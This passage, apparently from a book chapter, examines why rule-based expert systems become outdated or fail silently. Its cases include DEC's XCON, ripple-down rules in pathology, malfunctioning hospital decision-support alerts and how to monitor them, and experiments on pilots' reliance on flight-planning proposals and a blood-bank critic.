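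It is harder to say whether RIME made XCON easier to maintain. Soloway and colleagues assessed its potential while DEC was still writing the new version, so they could only forecast its effect on maintenance. Bachant, who co-wrote the study, had also worked on XCON. To show an improvement, DEC would have had to add comparable products to both versions and compare the hours spent and the mistakes made. RIME is better evidence that XCON was hard to maintain than that DEC solved the problem, since a company is unlikely to rewrite a program that works satisfactorily.

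### A task that kept growing

DEC also changed what it wanted from the program. The 15% of new rules that widened XCON's task covered work such as laying out cables and arranging equipment racks on the floor. This work had not been part of the original XCON's job, so these rules were not correcting earlier mistakes.

Other programs handled further parts of the sale. XSEL helped sales representatives adapt an order to a customer's needs, then passed the order and any special requirements to XCON. XSITE helped to prepare the customer's premises for the machine. With XSEL, DEC aimed to make sure that the computer suited the buyer as well as that the order was consistent and complete. *Expert systems for configuration at Digital*, a 1989 retrospective by members of the DEC team on a decade's work, describes a core of several configuration systems.

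Widening a program's task can lower its score even if it does the original task as well as before. Suppose a program gets 97 of 100 computer configurations right, and its owner then adds floor layouts, which it gets right 80% of the time whether or not the configuration is right. If an order counts as correct only when both parts are right, the score falls from 97% to about 78%.

DEC nearly cancelled R1 three times early on, according to Bobrow and colleagues, because people there expected a program called an expert to be one from the start, and the prototype kept making mistakes. Bobrow and colleagues compared it with a new employee, who needs time to learn the job however good the training was. The comparison is fair for the first years, but R1 went on needing 60 corrections a week, while most employees eventually learn a job well enough to need fewer.

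Developers can also push for more functions. O'Keefe and Preece's *The Development, Validation and Implementation of Knowledge-Based Systems* describes a study of four systems at General Electric whose developers tended to build too much. They kept testing and extending the program until the expert could think of no new functions or the money ran out. Each addition might well be correct, but somebody would have to maintain it.

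### What became of the other systems

XCON had a rich owner, a valuable task and people whose job was to look after its rules. To find out what happened to more ordinary systems, Gill (1995), in *Early Expert-Systems*, started from a catalogue of commercial applications compiled in 1987. He traced an important subset of them by telephone and collected detailed information about each. Over the five years to 1992, most of these systems fell into disuse or their owners abandoned them, while about a third continued to thrive.

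Gill noted that many suppliers had failed or reorganised, and that the market turned out to be about a tenth of the $4 billion that forecasters had predicted. In his analysis, many systems were short-lived for reasons other than failure to meet technical or economic objectives. He gave more weight to managerial problems: users did not accept the system, companies could not keep its developers, it was difficult to pass from developers to maintainers, and the organisation's priorities changed.

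Gill went back to a list of expert systems made before anyone knew which would last, which gave the method a clear advantage over the usual ways of counting them. *A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)* found published records of 440 systems in use, with many reports of faster work and better decisions. But people write articles about a system when it is new and successful, and seldom publish another when they switch it off. The trade press had a similar weakness. At the start of 1990, Cutter Information Corp.'s *Where Does the U.S. Expert Systems Market Stand Now?* relied largely on information from vendors and selected users, and acknowledged that its methodology was "less than scientific".

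Such a list still has gaps. Suppose a catalogue contains 120 systems, and a researcher traces 90 of them and finds 30 still in use. The survival rate appears to be a third, but if all 30 untraced systems have been abandoned, the true rate is a quarter. This is plausible, because an abandoned system whose developers have left is hard to find by telephone.

### Two meanings of a change in priorities

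A change in a company's priorities can make its rules wrong or unnecessary. For example, an imaginary paint factory has the rule "if any orders are waiting for the colour now in the tank, make those before cleaning it". The tank contains white, and three orders for white and three for blue are waiting. Each order takes an hour, and cleaning the tank takes two. By following the rule, the factory finishes all six orders in eight hours, and the first blue order is ready after six.

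The rule is good if the factory wants to make as much paint as possible. Then the owner decides to compete on speed and promises to deliver urgent orders within four hours. One of the blue orders is urgent, so the factory should clean the tank at once. That order would be ready in three hours, although finishing all the orders would take ten. The goal has shifted, as it did with the drought in the greenhouse, and the program will keep giving the old advice until somebody changes the rule. Insulin programs can have the same problem when doctors change their treatment targets.

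Suppose instead that the owner closes the paint line and buys paint from another company. The scheduling program again falls out of use because the company's priorities have changed. This time the rule is still correct, but there is no paint to schedule.

A manager could describe either case in an interview as a change in priorities, and both would count as abandonment, but only the first is a failure of the rules. Gill's finding makes shifted goals a plausible reason companies abandoned expert systems, but it does not show how often the goal inside the rules was the problem and how often the company had moved its money or attention elsewhere.

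### Whether the survey identifies causes

Gill's other explanations have a similar difficulty, because a single failure can involve all of them. For example, the developer of a program that checks insurance claims might leave in March. A new law takes effect in June, and nobody left in the office knows how to revise the rules. By September the staff have noticed wrong answers and are checking every claim by hand. In December the manager stops paying for the program and spends the money on something else.

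The manager might say the program failed because of other priorities, the staff because they could not rely on it, and a programmer because its developer left. Someone else might point out that the rules were out of date, which sounds like a technical failure. They would all be right. Identifying the cause requires knowing whether the program would have survived if the developer had stayed, and interviews after the failure are not a good way to find out. A better study would follow a group of systems from the beginning, record staff changes and overdue corrections before anyone knew the outcome, and then check whether these preceded the failures.

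Memory and self-interest could also distort the answers. People who built a system have some reason to remember that it worked well and that management lost interest. They may have believed this if the program met its targets when they last tested it. But a program that passed in 1987 could have been badly out of date by 1990 if the products it covered changed nearly as fast as DEC's.

It is also unclear how much of this was specific to expert systems. *Critical Issues in Abandoned Information Systems* (Ewusi-Mensah, 1997) found that companies of all sizes regularly cancelled information systems. It studied projects still in development, so it gives no survival rate to compare with Gill's third. Still, its findings give reason not to assume that ordinary business software fared better. A real comparison would need conventional programs of the same age, doing similar work in similar companies.

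The type of task may matter as much as the quality of management. O'Keefe and Preece argued that knowledge-based systems suited some tasks particularly well. In configuration, a system could prepare an order for manufacture in hours instead of days or weeks. In loan approval, a program can handle the routine applications and pass the rest to an expert, which is especially worthwhile if 80% or more are routine. They thought decision support for executives and professionals had gone much less well. People who make such decisions want to choose what information to gather and how to look at it, and they often found ways around programs that tried to impose an order on them. Woods had similarly warned that users' resistance was often a symptom of bad design.

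If O'Keefe and Preece are right, some apparent problems with user acceptance began with the choice of task. When a program took over decisions that people wanted to make themselves, better training or a more enthusiastic manager might not have persuaded them to use it, however good its rules were.

Gill's survey is more convincing as evidence that companies sometimes abandon expert systems that perform well. A few well-founded reports of abandoned systems that met their objectives are enough to show this, even if the causes of abandonment can't be separated. But a system could have met its objectives with some incorrect rules, because no panel of outside specialists judged these companies' rules as Yu and colleagues' evaluators had judged MYCIN's prescriptions.

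## Hospital rules whose surrounding data changed

Hospitals often get less warning than DEC did of changes that affect their rules. The rules depend on drug codes, department lists and outside databases, and the staff who change these may not know which rules use them. A rule can therefore stop working even though nobody has edited it and every specialist would still approve it.

GARVAN-ES1, an expert system at the Garvan Institute of Medical Research in Sydney, was an early example of how much upkeep medical rules need. Unlike MYCIN, it processed real patients' results for years, interpreting thyroid tests and adding comments to laboratory reports to help general practitioners manage their patients. *Two decades of Ripple Down Rules research* (Richards, 2009) reports that a 1986 review listed it among the first four medical expert systems to reach routine use, and that staff maintained it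 continuously from 1984 until at least 1989.

### Reasons that hold for one case

In 1990, Compton and Jansen argued that GARVAN-ES1 was hard to maintain because of the way experts give reasons. They held that experts justify a decision as correct and never report how they reached it. The justification varies with the context. It is accurate and adequate in that context, but it causes problems when someone stores it without the context as a general rule.

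In a hypothetical case, a pathologist reads a report with a high level of thyroid-stimulating hormone (TSH), which the body releases to make the thyroid work harder. The pathologist comments that the thyroid is underactive and, when a programmer asks why, cites the high TSH. That is a good reason for this patient. But a general rule based on it would add the same comment to the report of someone who already takes thyroid hormone tablets, when the useful comment is that the dose may be too low. The pathologist would have mentioned the tablets if they had been reading the second patient's report.

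If Compton and Jansen are right, longer interviews will not solve the problem, because the expert has no complete rule to recite. "Never" is a strong word for a conclusion drawn from one system, but the conclusion fits Clancey's finding that physicians often could not explain why a rule they followed was correct.

### Ripple-down rules

Compton and Jansen's remedy was ripple-down rules, a method that stores each rule with the case that prompted it. The expert starts with an almost empty rule base and runs real cases through it. When the program reaches a wrong conclusion, the expert adds a rule that corrects it for cases like that one. In the method's pure form, nobody deletes or rewrites an old rule.

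Richards illustrates this with a program that identifies animals. After five cases, its rules could look like this:

- If the animal croaks, it is a frog.
  - Except that if its back legs are short, it is a toad.
- Otherwise, if it has black spots, it is a leopard.
  - Except that if its colour is black, it is a panther.
- Otherwise, if it has stripes, it is a tiger.

The expert wrote the frog rule when a frog arrived and the leopard rule when a leopard did. Then a toad arrived that croaked and had black spots and short back legs. The program stopped at the first rule and concluded that the toad was a frog. To correct this, the expert compared the toad with the stored frog, picked the short back legs as a difference, and attached an exception to the frog rule.

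The stored frog is the frog rule's cornerstone case. The new condition is true of the toad and false of the frog, so the program still identifies the frog correctly. The expert can ignore leopards and tigers, because an animal that does not croak never reaches the exception. XCON's maintainers, by contrast, had to consider how a new rule might interact with thousands of others.

The drawback is repetition. If the expert later wants the program to state whether each animal is an amphibian or a mammal, this version needs an extra rule for each of the five existing rules, for a total of ten. A later version that allows several conclusions per case needs eight for the same animals.

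*Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules* describes PEIRS, a ripple-down rules system that commented on chemical pathology results at St Vincent's Hospital in Sydney from 1991 to 1995. A trainee pathologist built about 2,000 rules, all but 200 of them after the system went into use. PEIRS commented on about 100 of the roughly 500 reports the laboratory issued each day, and a pathologist checked its comments. PEIRS went out of use when the hospital installed a new information system that could not send it cases or receive its comments, which better rules would not have prevented.

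Members of the PEIRS group later founded Pacific Knowledge Systems, which sells the method to laboratories. Pathologists typically need a minute or two to add a rule. One rule base grew to 3,000 rules over eight years, and pathologists spent about 28 hours adding rules to it in the first year and about ten hours or fewer in each later year. Much of this information comes from the company, in which Compton owns a small stake. The hours measure how easily people add rules, not how often the comments are right.

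Ripple-down rules also depend on an expert noticing the wrong conclusion. In pathology the most frequent conclusion is "no conclusion", which means the results show nothing abnormal. A pathologist who checks only the comments will not notice that one is missing. More than 80% of the patient-specific reports from the company's customers now go out without a person checking them. *Knowledge based systems that have some idea of their limits* proposed a partial solution, a program that detects when a case is beyond its competence and requests help. This would expose some mistakes that would otherwise go unnoticed, but only if the program detects that the case is unusual.

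### The amiodarone alert

Many hospital rules now run in clinical decision support software, which gives clinicians alerts or advice about a particular patient. In *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016) investigated four failures at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. The hospital had developed its own outpatient record system, so the researchers could read its source code and interview its developers.

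One alert concerned amiodarone, a drug for irregular heartbeats that commonly makes the thyroid underactive and sometimes overactive. The system suggested a TSH test if a patient had taken amiodarone for at least a year and had not had the test within the last year.

The rule has good medical grounds. *Thyroid Monitoring and Amiodarone-Induced Thyroid Disease in Australian General Practice* followed 1,306 patients who started long-term treatment with amiodarone. Over 18 months, 17.3% of them had no recorded thyroid test, and more than a quarter of the others developed a thyroid disorder. In *Amiodarone‐related thyroid dysfunction and associated outcomes in patients with heart failure*, Rørth, Westergaard and colleagues linked such disorders to a 30% higher risk of death or admission for heart failure within a year, although this does not show that the disorders caused the difference. Guidelines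 now recommend a test every six months, so a specialist might want the Boston alert to appear sooner but would be unlikely to want it removed.

The alert failed in stages:

1. The record system stored each drug as a number. Amiodarone was 40, and the alert's logic tested for 40.
2. In November 2009, someone changed the drug's number to 7099. Nobody updated the alert.
3. Patients who were already taking amiodarone still had 40 in their records, so the alert went on working for them.
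4. Patients who started the drug after the change had 7099. The alert was not due for any of them until they had taken it for a year, so the failure had no visible effect in the first year.
5. After that, the number of alerts fell gradually, as patients with the old number stopped taking the drug and patients with the new one took their place.
6. In February 2013, Wright was demonstrating the system and chose this alert as an example. It did not appear for several test patients who should have triggered it. Staff corrected the logic the next day.

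The decline was hard to see because it was gradual and spread across doctors. Suppose a clinic has 100 patients who have taken amiodarone for at least a year. Each year a fifth of them stop, and the same number of newer patients complete their first year. Twelve months after the code changes, the alert still covers all 100. It covers 80 after two years and 64 after three, a loss of fewer than two patients a month. No single doctor would see more than a few of the patients who lost the alert.

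Wright and colleagues estimated how many alerts were missing at the real hospital by fitting a linear model to the daily counts from before and after the malfunction, allowing for growth over time and quieter weekends. The model predicted 33,293 alerts for the affected period, but the system produced 23,519, a shortfall of 9,774, or 29%. Fewer than 9,774 patients were affected, because the same alert can appear several times for one person. The estimate does not measure how many patients went untested or became ill.

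The specialists endorsed a rule about amiodarone, and the computer applied a rule about drug 40. Until November 2009 the two rules picked out exactly the same patients, so although a sceptic could call this an ordinary programming mistake, the program was applying the specialists' rule correctly up to then. The new drug code made this a changed scenario, like the lavender in the greenhouse, except that here the patients and the medicine stayed the same and only the hospital's way of recording them changed.

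### Three more failures in Boston

After the demonstration, the team graphed how often each of the system's 201 active alerts had appeared and looked for odd patterns. They investigated three more malfunctions.

| Alert | What went wrong | Effect | Estimated size | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid test for patients on amiodarone | The drug's code changed | Missing alerts | 9,774 | 3 years and 3 months |
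| Lead test for two-year-olds | Someone edited the rule | Missing alerts | 176,708 | 850 days |
| Reminders across the whole system | A software upgrade had a side effect | Unwanted alerts | 859,182 | A few days |
| Antiplatelet drugs for coronary artery disease | An outside drug-classification service failed | Unwanted alerts | 69,592 | 19 days |

Unlike the others, which failed although their rules were correct, the lead alert failed because an edit had made its rule incorrect. Massachusetts law requires regular lead tests for children, and the original rule was sound, but somebody added two conditions, on the patient's sex and smoking status, without specifying which values should match. The system treated both conditions as false for every child, so the alert never appeared. Wright and colleagues suspected that a staff member had opened the wrong rule. The manual change log had no entry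 for the edit and the automatic log was faulty, so the investigators had to retrieve old backup tapes to find out what the rule had contained.

In the upgrade, programmers tidied some code to make it easier to maintain, and the change was not supposed to affect the reminders. Afterwards, the record of a healthy two-month-old boy contained suggestions for mammograms, Pap smears and cholesterol screening. Many users reported the problem at once.

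The antiplatelet alert suggested drugs that reduce clotting, such as aspirin, for heart patients who were not taking one. It relied on a separate service to look up which drugs were in that class. After a server restart, a database fault made the service return an empty class, so the alert also appeared for patients who were already taking aspirin. Users complained almost immediately, but the teams involved needed weeks to trace the fault because the alert's own logic was correct.

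### Three ways to identify a drug

The antiplatelet rule's builders used drug classes to make the rule easier to maintain. If the amiodarone rule had been built that way, a new code might not have broken it. But it would then have depended on another system to keep the class up to date.

Builders can also have the system collect every product that contains a given ingredient. The result is a value set, a list of codes that a rule uses to recognise a group of drugs or diagnoses. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes an alert that failed because of such a list. The alert suggested treatment for smokers who were not taking any drug to help them quit. The list included varenicline, which American regulators had approved as a pill for quitting smoking in 2006. In 2021 they approved a varenicline nasal spray for dry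 eyes. When the spray entered the drug database, the system automatically added it to the list, so smokers who used it for their eyes no longer triggered the alert.

The amiodarone and smoking rules both used a drug's database entry to stand in for a fact about the patient. The amiodarone rule failed because nobody updated its code, while an automatic update to its list caused the smoking rule to fail. The smoking rule used the drug entry to tell whether a patient was already getting help to stop. Taking varenicline was a good substitute for that fact as long as people took the drug only to stop smoking, much as a patient's age was a good substitute for growing bone in MYCIN's tetracycline rule.

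The varenicline list was right when its builders made it and became wrong only when a new product arrived, but not all nine cases in the 2022 series involve a rule that was once correct. Several organisations had alerts that recommended beta-blockers for heart patients. The alerts failed to appear for people who used timolol, a beta-blocker, as eye drops for glaucoma, because the organisations' lists of beta-blockers did not restrict how a patient took the drug. If the drops were already on sale when the organisations drew up their lists, a specialist could have spotted the mistake at the time.

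Wright and colleagues recommend that builders consider such a restriction even for drugs that currently come in only one form. This is sensible, but another of their cases shows that the restriction does not suit every drug. One organisation had an alert for duplicate treatments that ignored pairs of drugs taken in different ways. This works for an antifungal shampoo and a tablet of the same drug, which a patient can safely use together, but not for anticoagulants, because a patient who takes one blood thinner by mouth and gets another by injection may well be getting too much. Only someone who knows why the drugs are dangerous can decide which ones need the restriction.

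### How common such failures are

For the 2016 study, Wright and colleagues also surveyed chief medical information officers, the physicians in charge of hospitals' clinical software, through a professional association's mailing list. Of the 29 who replied, 27 reported at least one malfunction, and 11 had four or more a year. Eighteen named software upgrades as a contributing cause, and the same number named changes to codes or data fields. None was totally confident that their hospital could catch every malfunction before it reached users, and 18 were not very confident or not confident at all.

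People who had experienced a malfunction may have been more likely to answer, so 27 out of 29 can't be used to estimate the share of American hospitals with this problem. It does show that the Boston hospital was not a rare exception. It also suggests that commercial systems fail, since most members of the association probably worked with one.

Wright, Ai and colleagues (2018), in *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions*, collected 68 cases from 14 American sites and classified them by cause, how they were discovered, when they began and how they affected the alerts. The most frequent causes were errors in building the rule, errors in conceiving it, and the introduction of new concepts or terms. Only the last clearly fits the pattern of a correct rule whose surroundings changed. Many of the other rules were presumably wrong from the start, so hospitals should not assume that a malfunctioning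 alert once worked correctly.

Malfunctions that produced unwanted alerts and malfunctions that suppressed necessary ones were both common in this collection. Their proportions are hard to interpret because the malfunctions were discovered mainly through users' reports. If the two kinds were equally common, but staff found 90 of every 100 malfunctions that produced unwanted alerts and only 20 of every 100 that suppressed necessary ones, 82% of the known cases would involve unwanted alerts.

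### Why people do not report a missing alert

A doctor who sees a mammogram reminder for a baby boy knows immediately that something is wrong. A missing thyroid alert is harder to notice, because the doctor would have to remember that the alert exists and that this patient meets its conditions. A doctor who remembers this will order the thyroid test, so the alert will have no reason to appear, and a doctor who has forgotten the test won't notice that the alert is missing.

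The absence of an alert is also normal. Suppose a working thyroid alert appears at only 30% of visits by patients on amiodarone, because most of them have had a recent test. A broken alert never appears, so each visit without an alert multiplies the odds that it is broken by 1/0.7, or about 1.43. A doctor who starts with a 1% suspicion should raise it to only 1.4% after one such visit and to about 26% after ten in a row, but few doctors keep count of alerts that did not appear.

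Doctors at least complain about unwanted alerts. When one organisation's alert recommended blood tests for people who used cyclosporine only as eye drops, doctors dismissed it with comments such as "cyclosporine is eye drops!", and the organisation learned of the error from those comments. The smoking alert drew no such comments, and one of the 2022 study's authors discovered its failure after happening to see a Facebook advertisement for the nasal spray.

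Unwanted alerts can still do harm. *WHERE DOES RESPONSIBILITY LIE?* (Prictor, 2022) cites findings that clinicians disable or ignore between 49% and 96% of alerts, so they can miss a real warning among the false ones. Complaints also do not always reach the right people. In Boston, users often knew about malfunctions that software developers and patient safety leaders were mostly unaware of.

Clinicians may also take the lack of an alert as a sign that nothing is wrong. Prictor describes a large Korean hospital that introduced a system to warn about or block dangerous drug orders. Orders above the maximum dose became less common, but nine still went through. Staff then found and corrected an error in the program, and saw no more such orders. Prictor points out that the system could have falsely reassured clinicians who relied on it. In a rule-based system, the lack of an alert means only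 that no rule matched the data, which can happen because the order is safe or because the rule contains the wrong code.

The absence of an alert means something somewhat different when a machine-learned filter screens prescriptions and suppresses alerts it rates as low risk. Zavaleta-Monestel, Mora-Jiménez and Arguedas-Chacón (2026), in *When Silence Signals Safety*, worry that pharmacists and doctors will come to treat the lack of an alert from such a filter as confirmation that a prescription is correct. That inference has some basis, because the software has at least assessed the prescription and rated its risk as low, whereas an older rule base may have no rule that covers the order. The editorial is a conceptual argument without data of its own, so it supports the worry but does not show how often clinicians make this inference.

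According to Prictor's analysis, clinicians are expected under Australian law to use their own judgement and catch faulty advice from software. A doctor can do this when the system recommends a second beta-blocker for a patient who already takes one, but it is much harder when the system wrongly recommends nothing.

### Monitoring the alerts

A hospital can spot a silent failure more easily than a doctor can, because it can count alerts across thousands of visits. In *Clinical decisions support malfunctions in a commercial electronic health record*, Kassakian, Yackel and colleagues (2017) examined up to five years of records for 226 alerts in the Epic record system at Oregon Health and Science University. One researcher picked out 21 suspicious patterns from graphs of the monthly counts. Four were malfunctions that neither users nor analysts had noticed before, eight had innocent explanations,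 and the team could not classify the other nine.

Two of the four resemble the amiodarone case. One alert reminded staff to record the height of patients in a blood-cancer clinic, because doctors calculate many chemotherapy doses from body surface area. It stopped when the clinic's department entry in the record system became inactive. These entries exist mainly for scheduling and billing, and administrators change them often. The other alert directed doctors to a standard set of orders when they ordered the blood thinner enoxaparin through a dummy entry in the drug list. During routine maintenance, pharmacy staff added the real entry to the list, doctors began choosing it, and the alert almost stopped appearing.

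The remaining two involved mistakes by the people in charge of the rules. Analysts switched off an influenza vaccination alert after each season and twice forgot to switch it back on. Someone also edited an alert about heart drugs directly, and the team could not establish why.

The four malfunctions occurred in 8,300 alert-months (one alert-month is one alert in use for one month). A hospital with 200 alerts has 2,400 alert-months a year, so at that rate it would have about 1.2 malfunctions a year. If the nine unclassified patterns were also malfunctions, it would have about 3.8. Both figures leave out failures that never showed on a graph.

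Looking at hundreds of graphs takes an expert's time, so Kassakian and colleagues also tested control charts, a statistical method from manufacturing. The chart compares each month's count with the long-run average. For a count of independent events, the standard deviation is roughly the square root of the average, so an alert that appears 100 times a month has a standard deviation of 10. The chart signals a problem if any of these things happens:

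- one count is more than three standard deviations from the average, here below 70 or above 130;
- two out of three consecutive counts are more than two standard deviations away on the same side;
- eight consecutive counts are on the same side of the average;
- six or more counts rise or fall steadily.

The tests for long runs matter most for a failure like the amiodarone alert. Suppose the invented clinic's 100 patients each triggered one alert a month. Once the decline began, the typical monthly count would take more than a year and a half to fall below 70. Eight months in a row below 100 could reveal the decline much sooner, even if no single month looked unusual.

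The charts could be used on 154 of the 226 alerts, since the others lacked a steady enough history. Among these 154, they flagged 18 of the 19 suspicious patterns the expert had found by eye, a sensitivity of 95%. They also flagged 44 alerts that had looked normal to the expert, so only 29% of the flagged alerts matched the expert's judgement. These percentages measure agreement with one person looking at graphs, not how well the charts find real malfunctions. Still, 62 flagged alerts over five years is about one a month, few enough for a hospital to investigate, though charts running live would probably flag some alerts more than once.

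This kind of monitoring detects changes in an alert's count, so it can miss an alert that has been wrong since its first day. It can also miss a smoking alert that fails only for the few smokers who use a particular nasal spray, because those failures may change the count too little for anyone to notice. Hospitals therefore also need to check the data that the rules use. Wright and colleagues recommended tools that list every rule affected by a change of code, and in the 2022 series they proposed an automatic notice whenever a known drug becomes available in a new form.

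Someone needs to act on the results of these checks. Zavaleta-Monestel and colleagues want each machine-learned system to have an accountable owner and preset limits on how far its performance may drift before someone intervenes. Rule-based alerts would benefit from the same arrangement. The owner's job would be demanding in many hospitals, because the drug list, the laboratory codes and the alerts belong to different departments.

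Staff can also test alerts on fictitious patients after every upgrade or change to a code. The Boston demonstration was in effect such a test, and within minutes it exposed a fault that had lasted more than three years. But to catch a change to a code, staff have to place a new order for the drug each time they test, on the screen doctors currently use. A fictitious patient created in 2008 would have had amiodarone on record as drug 40, so the alert would have kept appearing for that patient after it had stopped for new ones. The cornerstone cases in ripple-down rules have the same weakness. They are used to check that a new rule preserves old conclusions, but they store the data as it was when the case arrived.

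## Flight planners and blood banks: experiments with a system outside its range

A doctor or a pilot has to judge a program's advice one case at a time. Builders of brittle systems have usually relied on competent users to notice when a case falls outside the program's range and overrule the advice, as McCarthy trusted the physician to do for MYCIN's cholera patient. Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997), in *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems*, called this the typical "safety valve". They tested it on 30 airline pilots and 27 dispatchers, the airline staff who plan flights from the ground.

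User review of a program's proposals works best as a safeguard if seeing a proposal doesn't influence the user's own judgement. Suppose a program proposes a poor route on one flight in ten, and a pilot working unaided on such a flight would choose that route one time in ten. If seeing the proposal doesn't change that chance, pilots fly a poor proposed route on one flight in 100. If it raises the chance to four in ten, they do so on four flights in 100.

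### Three versions of a flight planner

Airline crews often change their route in the air because of a storm, a closed runway or a sick passenger. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, gave pilots a planning tool for this task. One screen showed a map with the current weather and a one-hour forecast. Another compared fuel, arrival time and distance for up to four routes. There were three versions:

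- In the sketching version, the pilot clicked on a series of navigation points to draw a route. The program calculated the altitudes, times and fuel but proposed no routes.
- In the on-request version, the pilot could also set limits on turbulence and precipitation and ask for the shortest route within them.
- In the automatic version, the pilot had both of these functions, but the program also proposed a route as soon as it detected a problem. This route avoided all forecast turbulence and precipitation and kept the original destination.

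The tool searched for routes instead of applying specialists' rules, so it was not strictly an expert system. *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, a report on the same experiment by Smith, McCoy and colleagues, treats the two kinds of program alike because the knowledge in either is likely to be incomplete for a complex task. In effect, the automatic version followed one rule: if the forecast puts bad weather on the planned route, propose the shortest route that avoids it. A dispatcher could well endorse that rule when the forecast is reliable. But the program treated every forecast as certain, so it made no allowance for a storm growing or moving unexpectedly.

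The 30 pilots came from eight major airlines and had flown an average of 9,300 hours on commercial aircraft. Layton and colleagues assigned ten at random to each version, trained them to use it, and gave everyone the same four problems in the same order. The pilots thought aloud as they worked.

### A route between two thunderstorms

The third problem was the only one the program's reasoning did not cover. The aircraft had just left Cheyenne, Wyoming, for San Antonio, Texas, and thunderstorms were scattered along much of the route. Some reached 43,000 feet, but the aircraft could climb no higher than 33,000.

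With its usual limits of no turbulence and no precipitation, the program proposed an eastern route that passed between two large, severe storms. The route was clear on the forecast map, but summer storms in Texas are known to be volatile, and these two could have grown and joined. If a pilot relaxed the limits to light turbulence and light precipitation, the program proposed a western route, which Layton and colleagues considered much better.

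| Version | Chose the poor eastern route | Worked out routes in more than one general direction |
|---|---|---|
| Sketching | 1 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| On request | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Automatic | 4 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

Smith, McCoy and colleagues state that one design caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor plan, but the counts were four pilots and one, a difference that could be due to chance. If the design had no effect, at least four of the five pilots in those two groups who went east would have been in the automatic group about 15% of the time.

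More surprisingly, pilots with the automatic version compared different directions more often than anyone else (last column). They already had one route on the screen, so a single sketch in another direction was presumably enough to count, but they clearly had not just accepted what the program offered.

Several of the pilots made the same mistake. They saw the proposed eastern route, worked out a western one, and opened the turbulence display. It showed moderate turbulence at some altitudes over the last third of the western route, so they rejected that route and went back to the eastern one without considering what would happen if the storms on either side of it grew. One of these pilots said afterwards that he would prefer the western route.

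A pilot with the on-request version asked for a proposal and also received the eastern one. He too found turbulence on the western route, but he raised the altitude of the affected stretch and went west. Instead of adjusting the western plan, the other pilots had dropped it because of the turbulence. Psychologists call their strategy elimination by aspects, in which a person rejects an option because it fails on one criterion, without weighing it as a whole against the alternatives.

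The strategy can also mislead someone who gets no proposal, so making people do the work themselves does not guarantee that they will consider the whole problem. The one sketching pilot who chose the poor eastern route built it a point at a time. He picked one early point because it was further from a storm than the alternative, and then considered only where to go from there. Those choices took him through the gap between the two severe storms, and he never compared the eastern route as a whole with the western one. When the researchers asked him later, he preferred the western route.

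### How a proposal changed what pilots looked at

The first problem gives stronger evidence that proposals influenced the pilots, although nobody chose a bad route. A line of thunderstorms blocked the way from Portland, Oregon, to the Chicago area, and all 30 pilots chose to go north around it. Nine of the ten pilots in each group that could get proposals took the program's route. Only two of the ten sketching pilots did, and six stayed further from the storm than that route would have taken them. Layton and colleagues calculated that differences this large would occur by chance less than 0.4% of the time.

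The sketching pilots had to choose each leg of the route. At one navigation point they could turn towards their destination or stay north for longer. They zoomed in on the map to decide, and saw that the shorter leg passed near the forecast storm. Some then wondered aloud whether the storm might move further north than predicted, and took the longer leg.

The 18 pilots who accepted the program's route could have opened the same view, but they didn't have to choose any legs themselves. They looked at the finished route on a map of the whole country, where it appeared to clear the storm, and checked the fuel and arrival time. It made little difference whether the program offered the route unasked or the pilot requested it.

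This explanation is more useful to a designer than saying that the pilots trusted the computer too much. Layton and colleagues had predicted that proposals would make people think less about uncertain forecasts, but they did not foresee this happening in this problem. They acknowledged that, much like the pilots with the automatic version, they had not considered that the storm might move.

Without the proposals, some pilots chose worse routes. In the second problem, from Oakland to Joliet, Illinois, a pilot could go north or south around a storm. The southern part of the storm looked smaller, and four of the ten sketching pilots went that way. They met headwinds, used about 3% more fuel and arrived about eight minutes later than they would have by the northern route. Three of the sketching pilots had not looked at the winds. With the other two versions, 19 of 20 pilots went north. In the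 Texas problem, one sketching pilot flew east around the entire storm area and used 24% more fuel than the western route required.

Layton and colleagues suggested that a program could force the pilot to compare routes by showing the best one on each side of a storm, and could warn when a route came too close to a developing storm. They cautioned that people might then consider only the routes on the screen. The Texas problem gives another reason for caution, because the pilots who went wrong with the automatic version had often compared two routes already. Those pilots needed to judge both routes by the same standards, including what would happen if the forecast was wrong.

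*Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning*, a companion report, describes an identical experiment with the 27 dispatchers. Smith, McCoy and Layton concluded from both groups in 1997 that a recommendation given early in a person's own evaluation can significantly affect how they assess the situation and judge the alternatives. A designer can change that timing without adding to the program's knowledge.

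### A critic in the blood bank

A program can also wait for the person to propose a solution, as in the critiquing systems, or critics, that Woods described. According to a general introduction by DRDC Valcartier, a Canadian defence research centre, a critic can comment on a partial solution as well as a finished one. It can work with limited knowledge because it does not have to produce a complete answer. A critic for pilots could warn that a route passes between two growing storms even if it could not find a better route.

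Researchers at Ohio State University built a critic called the Antibody Identification Assistant, or AIDA, for technologists in blood banks. Red blood cells carry molecules called antigens, which differ from person to person. Some patients have antibodies that attack antigens their own cells lack, so a laboratory has to identify these antibodies before it can choose safe blood for a transfusion.

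The technologist mixes the patient's serum, the liquid part of the blood, with cells from several donors whose antigens are known, and looks for a reaction such as clumping. In a simplified, invented case there are four donors and three antigens, called K, E and Jka:

| Donor | K | E | Jka | Reaction with the patient's serum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Present | Absent | Present | Clumping |
| 2 | Absent | Present | Absent | None |
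| 3 | Absent | Absent | Present | None |
| 4 | Present | Present | Absent | Clumping |

The usual strategy is to cross out possibilities. Donor 2's cells carry E and did not react, so the patient probably has no antibody to E. Donor 3's cells rule out an antibody to Jka in the same way. That leaves K, which fits both reactions. A real case involves many more antigens, a patient may have several antibodies at once, and it is easy to cross out the wrong one or forget one. If a technologist crossed out K here, a critic could point out that neither reaction now had an explanation.

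*The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)* (Guerlain, Smith and colleagues, 1995) compared technologists who used the critic with a control group without decision support. Over four cases, the group with the critic reached the wrong answer significantly less often. If the critic had made no difference, a result this strong would have occurred by chance less than once in 200,000 trials. This is much stronger statistical evidence than the four pilots against one, but this probability does not measure how many errors the critic prevented.

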